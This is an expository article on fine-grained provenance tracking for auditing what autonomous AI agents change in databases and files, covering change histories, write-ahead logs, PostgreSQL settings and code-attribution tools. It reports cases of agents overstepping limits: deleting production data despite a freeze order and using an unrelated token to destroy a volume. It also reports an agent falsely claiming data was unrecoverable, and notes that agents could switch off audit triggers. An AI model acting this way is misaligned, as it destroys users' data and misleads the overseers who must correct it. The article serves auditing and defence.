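# Fine-grained provenance tracking for auditing what autonomous agents changed

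## What an agent changes, and what an auditor must find out

Provenance is information about where a piece of data came from and what process produced it. Provenance tracking means collecting that information as the data changes. Fine-grained tracking covers units as small as one value in a database, while coarser methods track only whole tables or files. Tracking matters for AI agents because companies now let them write to databases, files and outside services, usually alongside employees and other programs. When one of an agent's changes turns out to be wrong, an auditor has to work out what the agent did and correct it. The auditor here is whoever does that work, such as an accountant, a security engineer or the founder of a small company.

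An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool may be a command line, a web search or a database connection. The model only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, assembles the prompt, finds requests to use tools in the model's output, runs those tools, adds the results to the next prompt and stores any memory the agent keeps between steps. When an agent deletes data, the model writes a request, the harness sends it to the database with a password or token, and the database carries it out. The database receives the command without the reasons for it. The prompt that led to the command stays in the harness, which usually has no record of what else the command touched in the database.

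A side effect is any lasting change that an agent makes outside its working context, the text that the model is working from. Many agents have no side effects. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical tax assistant that retrieves financial statements and estimates last quarter's revenue. If the estimate is off, the user gets a wrong answer, but nothing else changes. If the assistant also reconciles the accounts, overwrites earlier filings and submits the official return, every step writes to a data store and has legal consequences. A single request can set off a long chain of writes. For example, a call to a web service may start background jobs that call other services, save files and alter a database. Ang and colleagues warn that failures can spread through these systems before anyone detects them.

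Much business data sits in relational databases, which keep it in tables. A table of customer accounts has one row, or record, for each account. Every record has the same fields, such as a name, a phone number and a discount, and each field holds one value. Programs usually group changes to these values into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. In a bank transfer, the withdrawal and the deposit belong to one transaction, so a crash between them cannot lose the money. Cancelling a transaction undoes only its changes to the database, so if an agent sends an email halfway through, the email stays sent.

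### Two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a coding platform. The agent then deleted the app's live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by his own count, repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But the order existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's architecture enforced it. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the app used the same database for development and live data.

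The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions and that a rollback could not restore a database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which probably means that he started the rollback himself despite the agent's advice. The Stack found the feature in Replit's quick-start documentation, which described a rollback as returning the project to an earlier checkpoint (a saved snapshot) and discarding every later change, whether a person or the AI made it. The rollback that restored the executives' records would therefore also have removed any good work done since the checkpoint.

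Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, and the company began separating development databases from production ones. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now restores the development database only if the user asks, and a production database must be restored separately to a chosen point in time.

There is less public evidence for the Replit story than the amount of coverage suggests. The Stack noted that Lemkin never posted the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so the evidence is mostly his posts, the agent's messages and Masad's confirmation. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it told him it had deleted the database, and that he would have found it was wrong. Given what Masad confirmed, Lemkin was probably referring to the agent's claim that the data couldn't be recovered.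 Either way, he had little to go on at the time except the agent's word.

The second case is better documented, partly because the two companies involved disagreed in public. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, the Cursor editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day, gives the founder's account. The agent found that a credential did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. With one command, the agent deleted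 the production database and, it seemed, its backups. Crane timed the deletion at nine seconds.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. Its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, so Crane spent the Saturday helping to rebuild bookings from calendars, email confirmations and Stripe payment histories. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

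Railway restored the data, as both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirm in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). The "30 minutes" that both men mention starts from when they got in touch with each other. The outage lasted from the deletion on Friday afternoon until at least Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), says the customer got all its data back. Reports of three months of lost reservations therefore describe the situation that weekend, not the final outcome. PocketOS presumably still had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered in the meantime.

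Crane wrote that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so the backups were lost with the data, and he quoted Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab did not specify which of these copies the restored data came from. Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

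Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported another such case in July 2026, in which an agent mistook a production environment for a test one and the backups saved only part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that in September another agent deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds.

### Four questions

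Anyone who investigates an event like these has to find out what changed, who or what caused the change, what now depends on it, and how to reverse it.

Deletions are easier to detect than additions and edits, because people notice when their data is missing. Replit's agent both deleted records and made them up. The Register reports that Lemkin described a database of 4,000 fictional people. Counting missing records would not reveal the invented ones. An auditor needs a list of every record or field the agent changed, with its value before the change (the before-image) and its value after.

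To establish the cause of a change, an auditor needs to know, in part, who or what made it. Railway's system handled the command against PocketOS as it would have handled one from an ordinary deployment script, because both arrive with a valid token. If the log had contained only the token, an investigator would have traced the command to the person who created the token for managing domain names. The auditor also needs to know which instruction, document or earlier result led the agent to issue the command. When Crane asked the agent why it had acted, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may well be right, but a model writes such an explanation after the fact, so an auditor cannot accept it as evidence.

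A change's affected set is everything whose present state depends on that change, and it can include systems well outside the database. While PocketOS was running on its old copy, Stripe kept billing PocketOS's newest customers, who were missing from PocketOS's own records. The deletion's affected set therefore included Stripe's billing system, which the agent had never touched. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

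At both Replit and Railway, the early answers about whether the changes could be reversed were too pessimistic. Replit's agent ruled out a rollback that worked. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April 2026, a Railway employee gave the official answer that deletion through this route was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour grace period applied only to deletions from the dashboard. Less than two weeks later PocketOS lost its volume by the same route, and Railway got the data back. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. An auditor cannot assume that somebody has a copy, since in the case that Antipov reported the backups fell short. Even when a copy exists, the auditor must also know which later, legitimate changes a restore would wipe out.

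### A morning's work in the accounts table

The deletion of a whole database is unusual in that everybody knows within minutes that something is wrong. A small error among many correct changes, where every value looks plausible, is harder for an auditor to deal with. In an invented example of such an error, a company has an accounts table with 1,000 records, whose fields include a discount and a phone number.

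| Time | Who or what acts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | An agent | In one transaction, raises the discount of 40 accounts from 5% to 15%. For 34 accounts this is right, for 6 it is wrong. |
| 10:10 | A clerk | Corrects the phone number of account 17, which is one of the 6. |
| Between 10:00 and noon | Other employees | Make 300 legitimate changes to accounts outside the agent's 40. |
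| 11:00 | A billing job (a program that runs on a schedule) | Writes 200 invoices, one per account. Of these, 40 use the changed discounts, and 6 of the 40 are wrong. The company emails all 200. |
| Noon | Someone in the company | Finds the error. |

Suppose one of the six customers bought goods priced at $1,000 before discount. The invoice total is $850 when it should be $950. The invoice looks normal because 15% is an ordinary discount, and 34 other customers correctly received it that morning.

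With complete information, the auditor could answer all four questions exactly. The agent changed 40 discount fields, each with a before-image of 5%, and nothing else in those records. The transaction at 10:00 caused the error, and the clerk did not contribute to it, despite being the last person to edit account 17. Why the agent included the six accounts is a separate question, and the accounts table contains no information about it.

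The affected set of the agent's transaction includes 40 invoices and 40 emails. An invoice that depends on the agent's change can still be correct, as 34 of these 40 are. The other 160 invoices do not depend on the change, and neither does account 17's new phone number, although it is in the same record as a wrong discount.

To repair the damage, the company has to set six discounts back to 5%, keep the other 34 at 15%, preserve the clerk's phone number and the 300 other changes, and issue six corrected invoices. It also has to write to six customers, because no database operation can recall an email. Restoring the whole database to its state at 9:59 would be much quicker, but it would also discard 335 legitimate changes and 194 correct invoices.

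## Tables, records and fields as units of change

Restoring the accounts table to its 9:59 state reverts more than necessary, because it treats 1,000 records as one unit when only six contain an error, each in a single value. Databases can also track changes by record or by field. An auditor's findings depend partly on which of these options the company turned on before the agent started work, how finely the history divides time, and how precisely it identifies who or what made each change.

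### What each level stores

Table-level tracking adds one entry to a history for each operation that changes the table. Databricks' *Work with table history* describes a data platform where each such operation also creates a new version of the table, and users can query or restore older versions. Databricks' *Table history schema and operation metrics* lists an entry's contents, including the time, the user, the type of operation, its parameters and some counts. For the agent's transaction at 10:00, the entry would show an update to 40 records and the condition that selected them, but would not list the accounts. By default Databricks keeps entries for 30 days, but recent versions let users query the old data for only 7. An auditor who hears of the error after ten days could still read the entry but could not query the old values.

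Record-level tracking notes each record that an operation touched. Microsoft's SQL Server database has a minimal form called change tracking. According to Microsoft's *About Change Tracking (SQL Server)*, the only data it copies from the table is the primary key, the value that identifies a record (here, the account number). It can also show whether the change was an insertion, an update or a deletion, and which fields an update set. An auditor would learn that account 17's discount had changed, but not that it used to be 5%. A fuller form, described in Microsoft's *Use change data feed on Azure Databricks*, keeps the whole record as it was before and after each update.

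Field-level tracking makes one entry per changed value, with the record's key, the field name, the old value and the new value. The sales platform Salesforce offers this for up to 20 fields per type of record, or 200 with a paid add-on, and its *Field Audit Trail* excludes long text and formula fields. A company therefore has to guess in advance which fields will matter. If it tracked phone numbers but not discounts, and an agent wrongly changed a discount, there would be no entry for the change. According to Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce administrators, the history for some types of field shows who made a change and when, but not the old and new values.

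| Level | What the 10:00 transaction leaves behind | Does it show what changed? | Does it allow a reversal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | One entry and an older version of the table | Only the table and the number of records | Yes, while the older version lasts |
| Record, key only | 40 account numbers | Which records, and possibly which fields | No, the old values are missing |
| Record, with values | 40 records before and after | Which records and, by comparison, which fields | Yes |
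| Field | 40 discounts, each going from 5% to 15% | Which fields | Yes, for tracked fields |

The choice of level does not help the auditor answer the other two questions. An entry for a single field can omit who changed it and why, just as an entry for a whole table can, and none of the four kinds of entry shows what later depended on the new value.

### What a restore discards

Once the company has the old values from a backup, a write-ahead log or a row history, it can choose how much of the table to restore. The loss depends on that choice.

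| What the company returns to its 9:59 value | Legitimate changes it discards |
| --- | --- |
| The whole accounts table | 335 (34 discounts, 1 phone number, 300 others) |
| The 40 records that the agent changed | 35 (34 discounts, 1 phone number) |
| The 40 discount fields | 34 |
| The 6 wrong records | 1 (the phone number of account 17) |
| The 6 wrong discount fields | 0 |

A company can restore a smaller unit than it recorded. Databricks keeps old versions of whole tables, but a user can copy just six discounts out of the 9:59 version. However, Databricks' sample command for fixing incorrect updates matches old records to current ones and overwrites every field, so running it unchanged against the 9:59 version would discard all 335 changes. With a filter for the six accounts, it would lose only the clerk's phone number. If the user also limited the overwrite to the discount field, it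 would lose nothing.

Undoing the six wrong discounts without losing any correct ones also takes knowledge that no change history contains. All 40 entries look the same, so the auditor has to compare them with something else, such as the company's discount policy, to find the six. If nobody can tell which discounts are wrong, the company can only undo the agent's whole transaction, which removes 34 correct discounts even at field level.

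Tracking changes by table, record or field also does not identify the wrong invoices. A history of the invoices table would show 200 new records at 11:00. An auditor who knew from the billing job's code that it reads the discount field could match invoices to the 40 accounts by account number. Without that knowledge, the auditor would need provenance for the job's results to find the affected invoices.

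Restoring a table can cause new errors in programs that read it. Databricks warns that a program that continuously processes a table's updates may treat restored data as new and process it twice. If the billing job worked that way, restoring the accounts table could produce a second set of invoices.

### The units of time and actor

A log can be fine-grained in its units of data or in time, though people who ask for a "fine-grained" log often mean the former. Comparing two nightly copies of an accounts table value by value shows which values differ, but not when they changed between the two copies. Databricks' table history has an entry for every operation, but it tracks changes in units larger than individual values.

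A snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment, is the coarsest unit of time. Comparing a snapshot from 9:59 with one from noon would show at most 341 differences, without distinguishing the agent's 40 changes from the rest. It would also miss any change that was later reversed. Suppose the clerk had noticed the wrong discount on account 17 and reset it to 5% at 11:30. Both snapshots would show 5%, even though the 11:00 invoice used 15%. SQL Server's change tracking has a similar gap. Microsoft recommends it for applications that don't need to know how often a record changed or what values it held in between.

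Tracking by transaction separates the agent's work at 10:00 from the clerk's at 10:10. Tracking by statement, a single command within a transaction, can also separate changes made within the same transaction. If the agent had raised 34 discounts with one statement and 6 with another, a statement-level history would show which discounts each statement raised, and the condition in the second statement might explain the error.

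A change can be attributed to a service account (a login for programs, which several programs may share), a particular agent, one run of that agent, or one tool call within the run. A database normally receives the login and little else. The harness can add the rest if the database has a place to store it. Databricks' history has a field for the user's own notes on each operation. Microsoft's *SQL Server 2008 Change Tracking (CT) and Change Data Capture (CDC)* shows that a SQL Server statement can carry a short text that the database stores with the change. If the harness writes the identifiers of the run and the tool call there, an auditor can trace the discount on account 17 to the request that changed it, and then to the prompt if the harness kept it.

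One tool call may start a script that commits ten transactions, and one transaction may stay open across several calls. A log that identifies only the call or only the transaction will sometimes group changes that an auditor needs to separate.

### Cases that strain the definitions

An agent may change 40 discounts by loading all 1,000 accounts, editing 40 and writing all 1,000 back. SQL Server's change tracking would report 1,000 changes, because it counts a field as changed even if an update sets it to the value it already had. Comparing each field's old and new values would give 40, which is the useful number for a repair. But a write that changes nothing can still matter. If a clerk reviews an account and saves it with the discount unchanged at 15%, the clerk has confirmed that figure, and an auditor should be cautious about undoing it. It seems safest to log every write with both the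 old and new values and filter out the identical pairs later.

Changes to a table's structure are harder to audit. Suppose a developer renames the discount field at 11:30 and starts storing discounts as fractions, so that 15 becomes 0.15. The before-image for account 17 is still 5, which would now mean 500%. On Azure Databricks, a query of the change data feed fails if a column was renamed, removed or retyped within the query's range, and Microsoft tells users to split the query at that point. The auditor then has to match the old field to the new one and convert the values.

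Field-level tracking also can't separate changes made within a single field. Many applications keep a whole document in one field, often in JSON, a text format for named and nested values. If the accounts table kept each account's discount and phone number in one JSON field, restoring six fields would discard the clerk's correction, just as restoring six records does. Microsoft notes that SQL Server's change data capture, which does keep old values, doesn't track changes to individual elements inside a field of XML, another document format. An auditor who has both versions of the document can still compare them and restore only the discount.

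A record that is deleted and entered again may or may not count as the same record. If the new entry reuses number 17, a history sorted by account number combines two records, and if it gets number 1001, the customer's history breaks off. Deleting a Salesforce record also deletes its field history, except for entries already copied to the paid archive, which by default happens only after 18 months. An agent that updates accounts by deleting and re-creating them would probably erase the recent history of every account it touched.

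Some fields depend on each other. Suppose each account also held a net price, which must equal the list price minus the discount. For a list price of $1,000, the agent's change would have lowered the net price to $850, and resetting only the discount would leave 5% next to $850. If the database computes the net price, it will correct it automatically. If the application writes the net price, the auditor has to restore both fields. A rule can also link several records, such as the two sides of a bank transfer. Selective undo, which reverses chosen changes and keeps later ones, has to respect such rules, so the right unit for reversing a change may be larger than the right unit for recording it. This favors recording the smaller unit, because an auditor can group field entries together but cannot recover old and new values from an entry that holds only an account number.

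### Files, lines and edits

The same choices come up when an agent writes files. A file roughly corresponds to a table and a line to a record, though an edit may change only part of a line. Turso's *Audit Filesystem Changes* describes how AgentFS, a file system for agents, can list the files that a session created, modified or deleted. A separate timeline shows each tool call with its parameters and result. AgentFS therefore combines a coarse unit of data, the file, with a fine unit of actor, the tool call. Lines are harder to track than records because they have no keys. Inserting a line at the top of a file turns line 17 into line 18.

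Most programmers keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores a snapshot of the project whenever somebody commits changes. Its "blame" command shows the commit that last changed each line in a file, along with the author and date. However, the last person to change a line may not have caused the error in it. Blame also does not show deleted lines.

Agents often commit under a developer's account. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that blame doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made a change. Other signs of an agent don't settle the question either. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a media player project whose maintainer rejected a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) as probably AI-generated, while the contributor insisted that AI had only autocompleted code. The paper also cites a dataset in which 5.0% of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests contained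 explicit agent identifiers. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out agents whose users had removed the identifiers.

A commit also often covers too much time. A programmer in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) was annoyed when AI edits were mixed with their own uncommitted lines, because the two were hard to separate later. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that a commit history cannot show the errors an agent made and fixed before committing. Those errors may not matter to someone who reviews only the finished code, but they matter a great deal if the agent ran the faulty version against live data before fixing it.

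Labelling a whole commit or pull request as AI-written is simple but hides any mix of human and AI work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a pull request with a human-written outline, generated code and tests, and later human repairs. It describes labelling every line as more precise but noisy.

The main proposal for a common line-level format is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification from the maker of the editor that PocketOS was using. A trace record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the line ranges that each conversation produced. It can also label a range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model and link to the conversation. To look up a line, a tool runs blame to find the revision that last changed it, fetches the trace for that revision and finds the range that contains the line. An optional hash, a short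 code computed from the text, helps track lines that move.

Agent Trace is still at version 0.1.0 and has errors and gaps. The schema's version pattern rejects "0.1.0", which the specification's own examples use. More seriously for an auditor, the revision and the link to the conversation are both optional, so a valid record can attribute lines 1 to 50 of a file without identifying the file's revision. Cursor counts deletions as contributions, but a deleted line has no position in the new revision, so line ranges cannot record it. The specification lets each tool decide how to store traces and how to handle rebases, which rewrite commits and so change the identifiers that the traces point to. It also lets each tool decide how to treat code that an agent produces through a script, though Cursor recommends attributing it to the agent and suggests comparing the files before and after the script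 runs.

After each tool call that edits a file or runs a shell command, Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks lines that the developer types between calls as human. When the developer commits, it attaches a note to the commit that assigns ranges of lines to agent sessions, and it rewrites these notes after a rebase. agentdiff, which writes records in the Agent Trace format, depends on what each agent's harness reports. For Claude Code it lists only the three file-editing tools, so it would probably miss a file that the agent rewrote from the command line. For OpenAI's Codex it captures changes only per task.

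These tools also differ in how much of the conversation they link to a line of code. Git AI links a line to a whole session, which may cover several unrelated tasks. Linking it to a single prompt can be too narrow, because the prompt that triggers an edit is often just "go ahead". *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) groups the prompt that changed the code with the planning prompts before it. For some agents it uses a rule of thumb, including up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. It also keeps the earlier groups for each line, so a later edit doesn't hide the reasons for a previous one.

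Of the 24 people whom Albu and colleagues surveyed, 21 said this grouping gave at least a fairly clear picture of the developer's intent, though they judged it from screenshots and most had little professional experience. Some thought that labeling code as either human or agent was too simple when both had worked on it. Tracybot still attributes a block of the agent's code to the agent after a person edits it, if the new version is similar enough to the old one by a standard measure of text similarity. This makes sense for reformatting, but if a developer mistakenly changed a discount from 5 to 15 in a long block, the block would probably still pass the test and Tracybot would attribute the error to the agent. Tracybot can also make the opposite mistake, because it attributes every untraced line to a human, including lines from agents it doesn't support.

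## Write-ahead logs and row histories

Git AI has to work out an agent's edits by comparing files before and after each tool call. A database provides a more direct source because it records each change in a write-ahead log before making the change permanent. Most relational databases keep such a log even when nobody plans an audit. However, the log is meant for crash recovery, so it may omit information an auditor needs, including the value before the change.

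### How the log works

A database stores records in blocks called pages, which usually hold many records each. To change a record, it copies the page into memory, changes it there and writes it back to disk later, because writing every change to disk immediately would be slow. If the server loses power before the page is written back, the copy in memory is lost and the database has to rebuild it from the log. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) described a way of doing this that IBM built into its DB2 database and several other systems.

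Each log record in ARIES describes one update. It has a log sequence number (LSN), which rises with every new record. It also has the transaction's identifier, the LSN of the same transaction's previous record, the page, and the data for undoing and redoing the update. In simplified form, the agent's transaction at 10:00 might look like this:

| LSN | Transaction | Previous LSN | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
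| 101 | 730 | None | Account 3: discount from 5 to 15 |
| 102 | 730 | 101 | Account 17: discount from 5 to 15 |
| 103 to 140 | 730 | 102 to 139 | The other 38 discounts |
| 141 | 730 | 140 | Commit |

The database must not write a changed page to disk until the undo data for that change is in the log on disk. It also must not treat a transaction as complete until all of the transaction's log records, including the commit record, are on disk. It can write the changed pages later.

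A database needs undo data only if it may write uncommitted changes to disk, and redo data only if it may commit without writing every changed page. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison show that ARIES allows both, so it needs both kinds of data.

From time to time the database also logs a checkpoint, which lists the transactions in progress and the pages whose latest changes exist only in memory. Without checkpoints, recovery would have to start from the beginning of the log.

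Suppose the server crashes when the log on disk ends at LSN 125. On restart, ARIES makes three passes:

1. **Analysis.** The database reads forward from the last checkpoint and finds that transaction 730 never committed. It also works out where the next pass must begin, which may be before the checkpoint.
2. **Redo.** The database reapplies every logged update that is missing from the pages on disk, even those of transaction 730. Each page carries the LSN of its latest update. If the page with account 17 carries LSN 90, the database reapplies record 102. If it carries 102 or higher, the database skips that record.
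3. **Undo.** The database works backwards from 125 to 101 and resets each discount to 5. For every reversal it writes a compensation log record, which points to the next update to undo. If the server crashes again halfway through, the database can continue from there without undoing anything twice.

All 40 accounts are then back at 5%, as if the agent had never started.

### Why recovery keeps a committed error

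If the crash comes slightly later, when record 141 is already on disk, recovery instead makes sure that all 40 discounts are 15%, including the six wrong ones. Crash recovery reverses only unfinished transactions, so it does not undo the agent's error, which by noon has been committed for two hours.

An ARIES log contains the old discounts, but the company couldn't safely restore them by running the undo pass on transaction 730 at noon. Undoing an unfinished transaction is fairly safe because the database typically locks each changed record until the transaction ends, so other transactions usually can't build on its changes. Once the agent's transaction committed and its locks were released, the billing job could read the new discounts and put them on invoices. The undo pass doesn't check for such consequences. It also reverses whole transactions (or everything after a chosen point in one),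 so it would remove the 34 correct discounts too.

The log may not contain a before-image. Mohan and colleagues note that logging the amount is enough for additions and subtractions. If the agent added 10 to each discount, the log might contain only "+10". An auditor could still undo the change by subtracting 10, but would have to work back from a known value to learn that a discount used to be 5%.

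### From pages to rows in PostgreSQL

By contrast, PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, mostly leaves old values out of its write-ahead log by default, because recovery doesn't need them. PostgreSQL's *WAL Internals* describes an LSN as a position in the log, counted in bytes, and recovery as a forward scan from the latest checkpoint that redoes changes. There is no undo pass, because an update writes a new version of the row and leaves the old version in the table until a later clean-up. After a crash, PostgreSQL ignores any version that an uncommitted transaction wrote.

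The raw log is also hard to read. It describes changes to storage, and PostgreSQL normally logs an entire page the first time it changes after a checkpoint. Logical decoding translates the log into changes to rows. A decoder collects each transaction's changes and normally passes them on when the transaction commits. For the agent's transaction, it would produce a "begin" message, 40 updates and a "commit" message.

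Decoding omits row changes from transactions that rolled back. If an agent raised all 1,000 discounts, noticed the mistake and cancelled the transaction, an auditor with only the decoded changes would not know about the attempt. This doesn't affect repairs, but it might matter to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the table again.

A program reads decoded changes through a replication slot, which records its position in the log. The slot must exist before the changes are made, so one created at noon cannot be used to decode a transaction from 10:00. PostgreSQL keeps all log files that a slot's reader still needs, so a reader that stops working can cause the log to fill the disk, as Supabase's *Postgres Logical Replication Concepts* warns. An administrator can limit how much of the log is kept for a slot, but a reader that falls too far behind then loses part of the history.

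After a crash, a slot may also return to an earlier position and send recent changes again, according to PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding Concepts*. An audit program has to compare LSNs and skip changes it has already stored, or the agent will seem to have changed some discounts twice.

### One discount change under two settings

A setting on each table, the replica identity, controls how much of the old row PostgreSQL logs. Its main purpose is to let a second database that keeps a copy of the table find the row that changed. By default, PostgreSQL logs only the old primary key, and only when it is needed to find the row. If someone renumbers account 17 as 1017, PostgreSQL logs the old number. If only the discount changes, the new row already contains the right number, so PostgreSQL logs no old values. This is easy to get wrong, and *Clarify presence of old values when not using REPLICA IDENTITY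 FULL* corrects the manual of Debezium, a program that reads decoded changes, on this point.

If the accounts table had only three fields, the decoded event for account 17 at 10:00 would look roughly like this under the default setting:

```
table public.accounts: UPDATE:
  account:17 discount:15 phone:'555-0117'
```

With the setting REPLICA IDENTITY FULL, PostgreSQL logs the whole old row as well:

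```
table public.accounts: UPDATE:
  old-key:   account:17 discount:5  phone:'555-0117'
  new-tuple: account:17 discount:15 phone:'555-0117'
```

The default event doesn't contain the old discount or show that the discount changed. The clerk's correction at 10:10 would produce an event of the same form, with a discount of 15 and a new phone number. An auditor with only these two events could not tell which of them raised the discount. With the FULL events, the auditor can tell by comparing the old and new rows.

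A repair should copy only the discount from the old row, to keep the clerk's correction.

Decoders can present the same change differently. *On the performance impact of REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in Postgres* (Golubenco, 2023) gives sample events from the wal2json decoder, which prints the row's key under "oldkeys" even with the default setting. A quick check for old values could therefore pass even though every old value except the key is missing.

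Of PostgreSQL's remaining two settings, one uses another unique index in place of the primary key, and the other logs nothing about the old row, which can stop an application. Jungwirth (2024), in *Postgres REPLICA IDENTITY*, tested the second setting on PostgreSQL 17 with a table in a publication, which is a list of tables whose changes PostgreSQL sends to subscribers. PostgreSQL rejected updates to the table even when nobody was subscribed. Without a publication, logical decoding leaves out the information about the old row.

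In *BUG #19434*, a report on PostgreSQL 18.3, McLaughlin complains that replica identity controls both how a copy identifies a row and which old values go into the log, though the two are unrelated. Auditors have the same problem. The accounts table already has a suitable key, but the company would have to treat the whole row as the key to keep the old discounts in the log.

### What the old rows cost

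Golubenco worked for Xata, a company that sells a PostgreSQL-based service and was considering using FULL itself. He concluded from PostgreSQL's source code that FULL roughly doubles the size of log entries for updates. They grow by much more if a row contains large values that PostgreSQL stores separately, because PostgreSQL has to fetch and log those values even when the update doesn't change them. Entries for insertions stay the same size, and entries for deletions contain the whole row instead of just the key.

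Xata then ran a benchmark with many updates and many large values, meant to approximate a realistic worst case. Peak CPU time rose from 30% to about 35%, and the reader's peak delay also grew modestly. This was one vendor's 2023 test on a machine the workload didn't push to its limit, so it is weak evidence for other systems. AWS's *Avoiding performance issues with REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in RDS for PostgreSQL* repeats the estimate of a doubling but adds no measurements.

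AWS advises against FULL in most cases, but its strongest objection is to slow searches in the receiving database. Before PostgreSQL 16, a receiver without a suitable key had to scan its entire table for every update or delete. This shouldn't affect a company that only appends events to an audit history, since it never has to find the old row, but the company would still have to handle the extra log volume.

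An audit program can avoid FULL by copying the table when it starts, applying each event to the copy, and looking up the old discount there before overwriting it. Golubenco and AWS mention this option. It moves the extra work out of the main database, but if the program misses a change to a row, it will report the wrong old value for the next one. For a table as small as the accounts table, FULL seems the better choice.

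### Triggers, temporal tables and change data capture

Change data capture streams a database's changes to other systems, often from its log. Companies also build row histories with triggers or temporal tables.

A trigger is a function that the database runs when a row changes. An audit trigger can copy the old row into a history table, along with the time and the login. The copy is part of the same transaction as the change, so either both are saved or neither is. Audit triggers slow down writes. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, measured a simple update at 0.390 milliseconds without a trigger and 0.436 with one that inserted a log entry, an increase of 11.8%. In a heavier standard workload with three such triggers, the increase was 9.6%. These figures probably date from around 2018, since a related CYBERTEC test used PostgreSQL 10.4, a version from that year.

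In a system-versioned temporal table, the database keeps every old version of a row and records when each version was current. A user can then query, for example, an accounts table as it stood at 9:59. SQL Server and MariaDB have such tables, while PostgreSQL 18 has no built-in equivalent. The versions show what changed and when, but they don't identify who made the change unless the application stores that in a separate field.

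Change data capture reads the log after the commit, so the agent's transaction doesn't wait for it. It can also store the history in a separate system that the agent can't access. YugabyteDB Tips' *Build an External Field-Level Audit Trail with YugabyteDB CDC* uses this approach for a PostgreSQL-compatible database and turns each row change into one entry per field.

| Method | What it can miss | How long the history lasts | Who can switch it off |
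| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Changes while the trigger is off, and tables without one | Until someone deletes it from the history table | The table's owner |
| Temporal table | Changes while versioning is off | Until the company's chosen expiry date, if any | Anyone with full control of the table |
| Change data capture | Changes before the slot existed or after it failed, and old values without FULL | As long as the receiving system keeps it | An administrator can remove the slot, and the table's owner can turn off FULL |

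The last column matters more with agents than with most employees because agents often use the application's login, which may own the tables. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE*, an owner can disable a table's ordinary triggers and change its replica identity. An agent could disable an audit trigger without bad intentions, as an obvious fix for a slow update or an error the trigger caused. The simplest protection is to give the agent a login that can change rows but doesn't own the table.

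PostgreSQL's TRUNCATE command removes all rows from a table at once, without running the triggers that fire for each deleted row. The decoded log records the truncation but not the old rows, even under FULL. If an agent truncated the accounts table, the company would need earlier history or a backup to recover the records. SQL Server doesn't allow truncating a temporal table while versioning is on.

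Decoded row changes also omit changes to a table's structure. begriffs' *wal2sql--0.1.sql*, part of an open-source tool, records these with a trigger that adds the text of each structural command to the log after the command runs.

### Adding the agent's run to the log

Even with FULL on, the log doesn't record reads, because a read changes nothing the database would have to recover. When the billing job reads account 17's discount at 11:00, the log records the new invoice but not that the job used the discount to calculate it. Reenactment, which recomputes a past transaction as a query over the old data, can recover some of these links if the old versions still exist.

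The log has no field for the purpose of a change either, and it contains little about who made it. In *Auditing via logical decoding*, a 2018 discussion among PostgreSQL developers, Scott wanted to replace his firm's audit triggers because they slowed the database down, but he found that PostgreSQL's standard decoder didn't supply the user name, the application's name, the client's host name or the text of the query. In 2025, Oracle staff asked for session information to be added to the log in *New feature request for adding session information to PostgreSQL transaction log*.

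In answer to that request, Freund (2025), a PostgreSQL developer, recommended a function that already exists. It writes a message of the caller's choice into the log without changing any table. A harness could use it to label the agent's transaction with the run and the tool call:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(
  true, 'audit', '{"run": "r-58", "tool_call": 7}');
UPDATE accounts SET discount = 15
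  WHERE account IN (3, 17, ...);
COMMIT;
```

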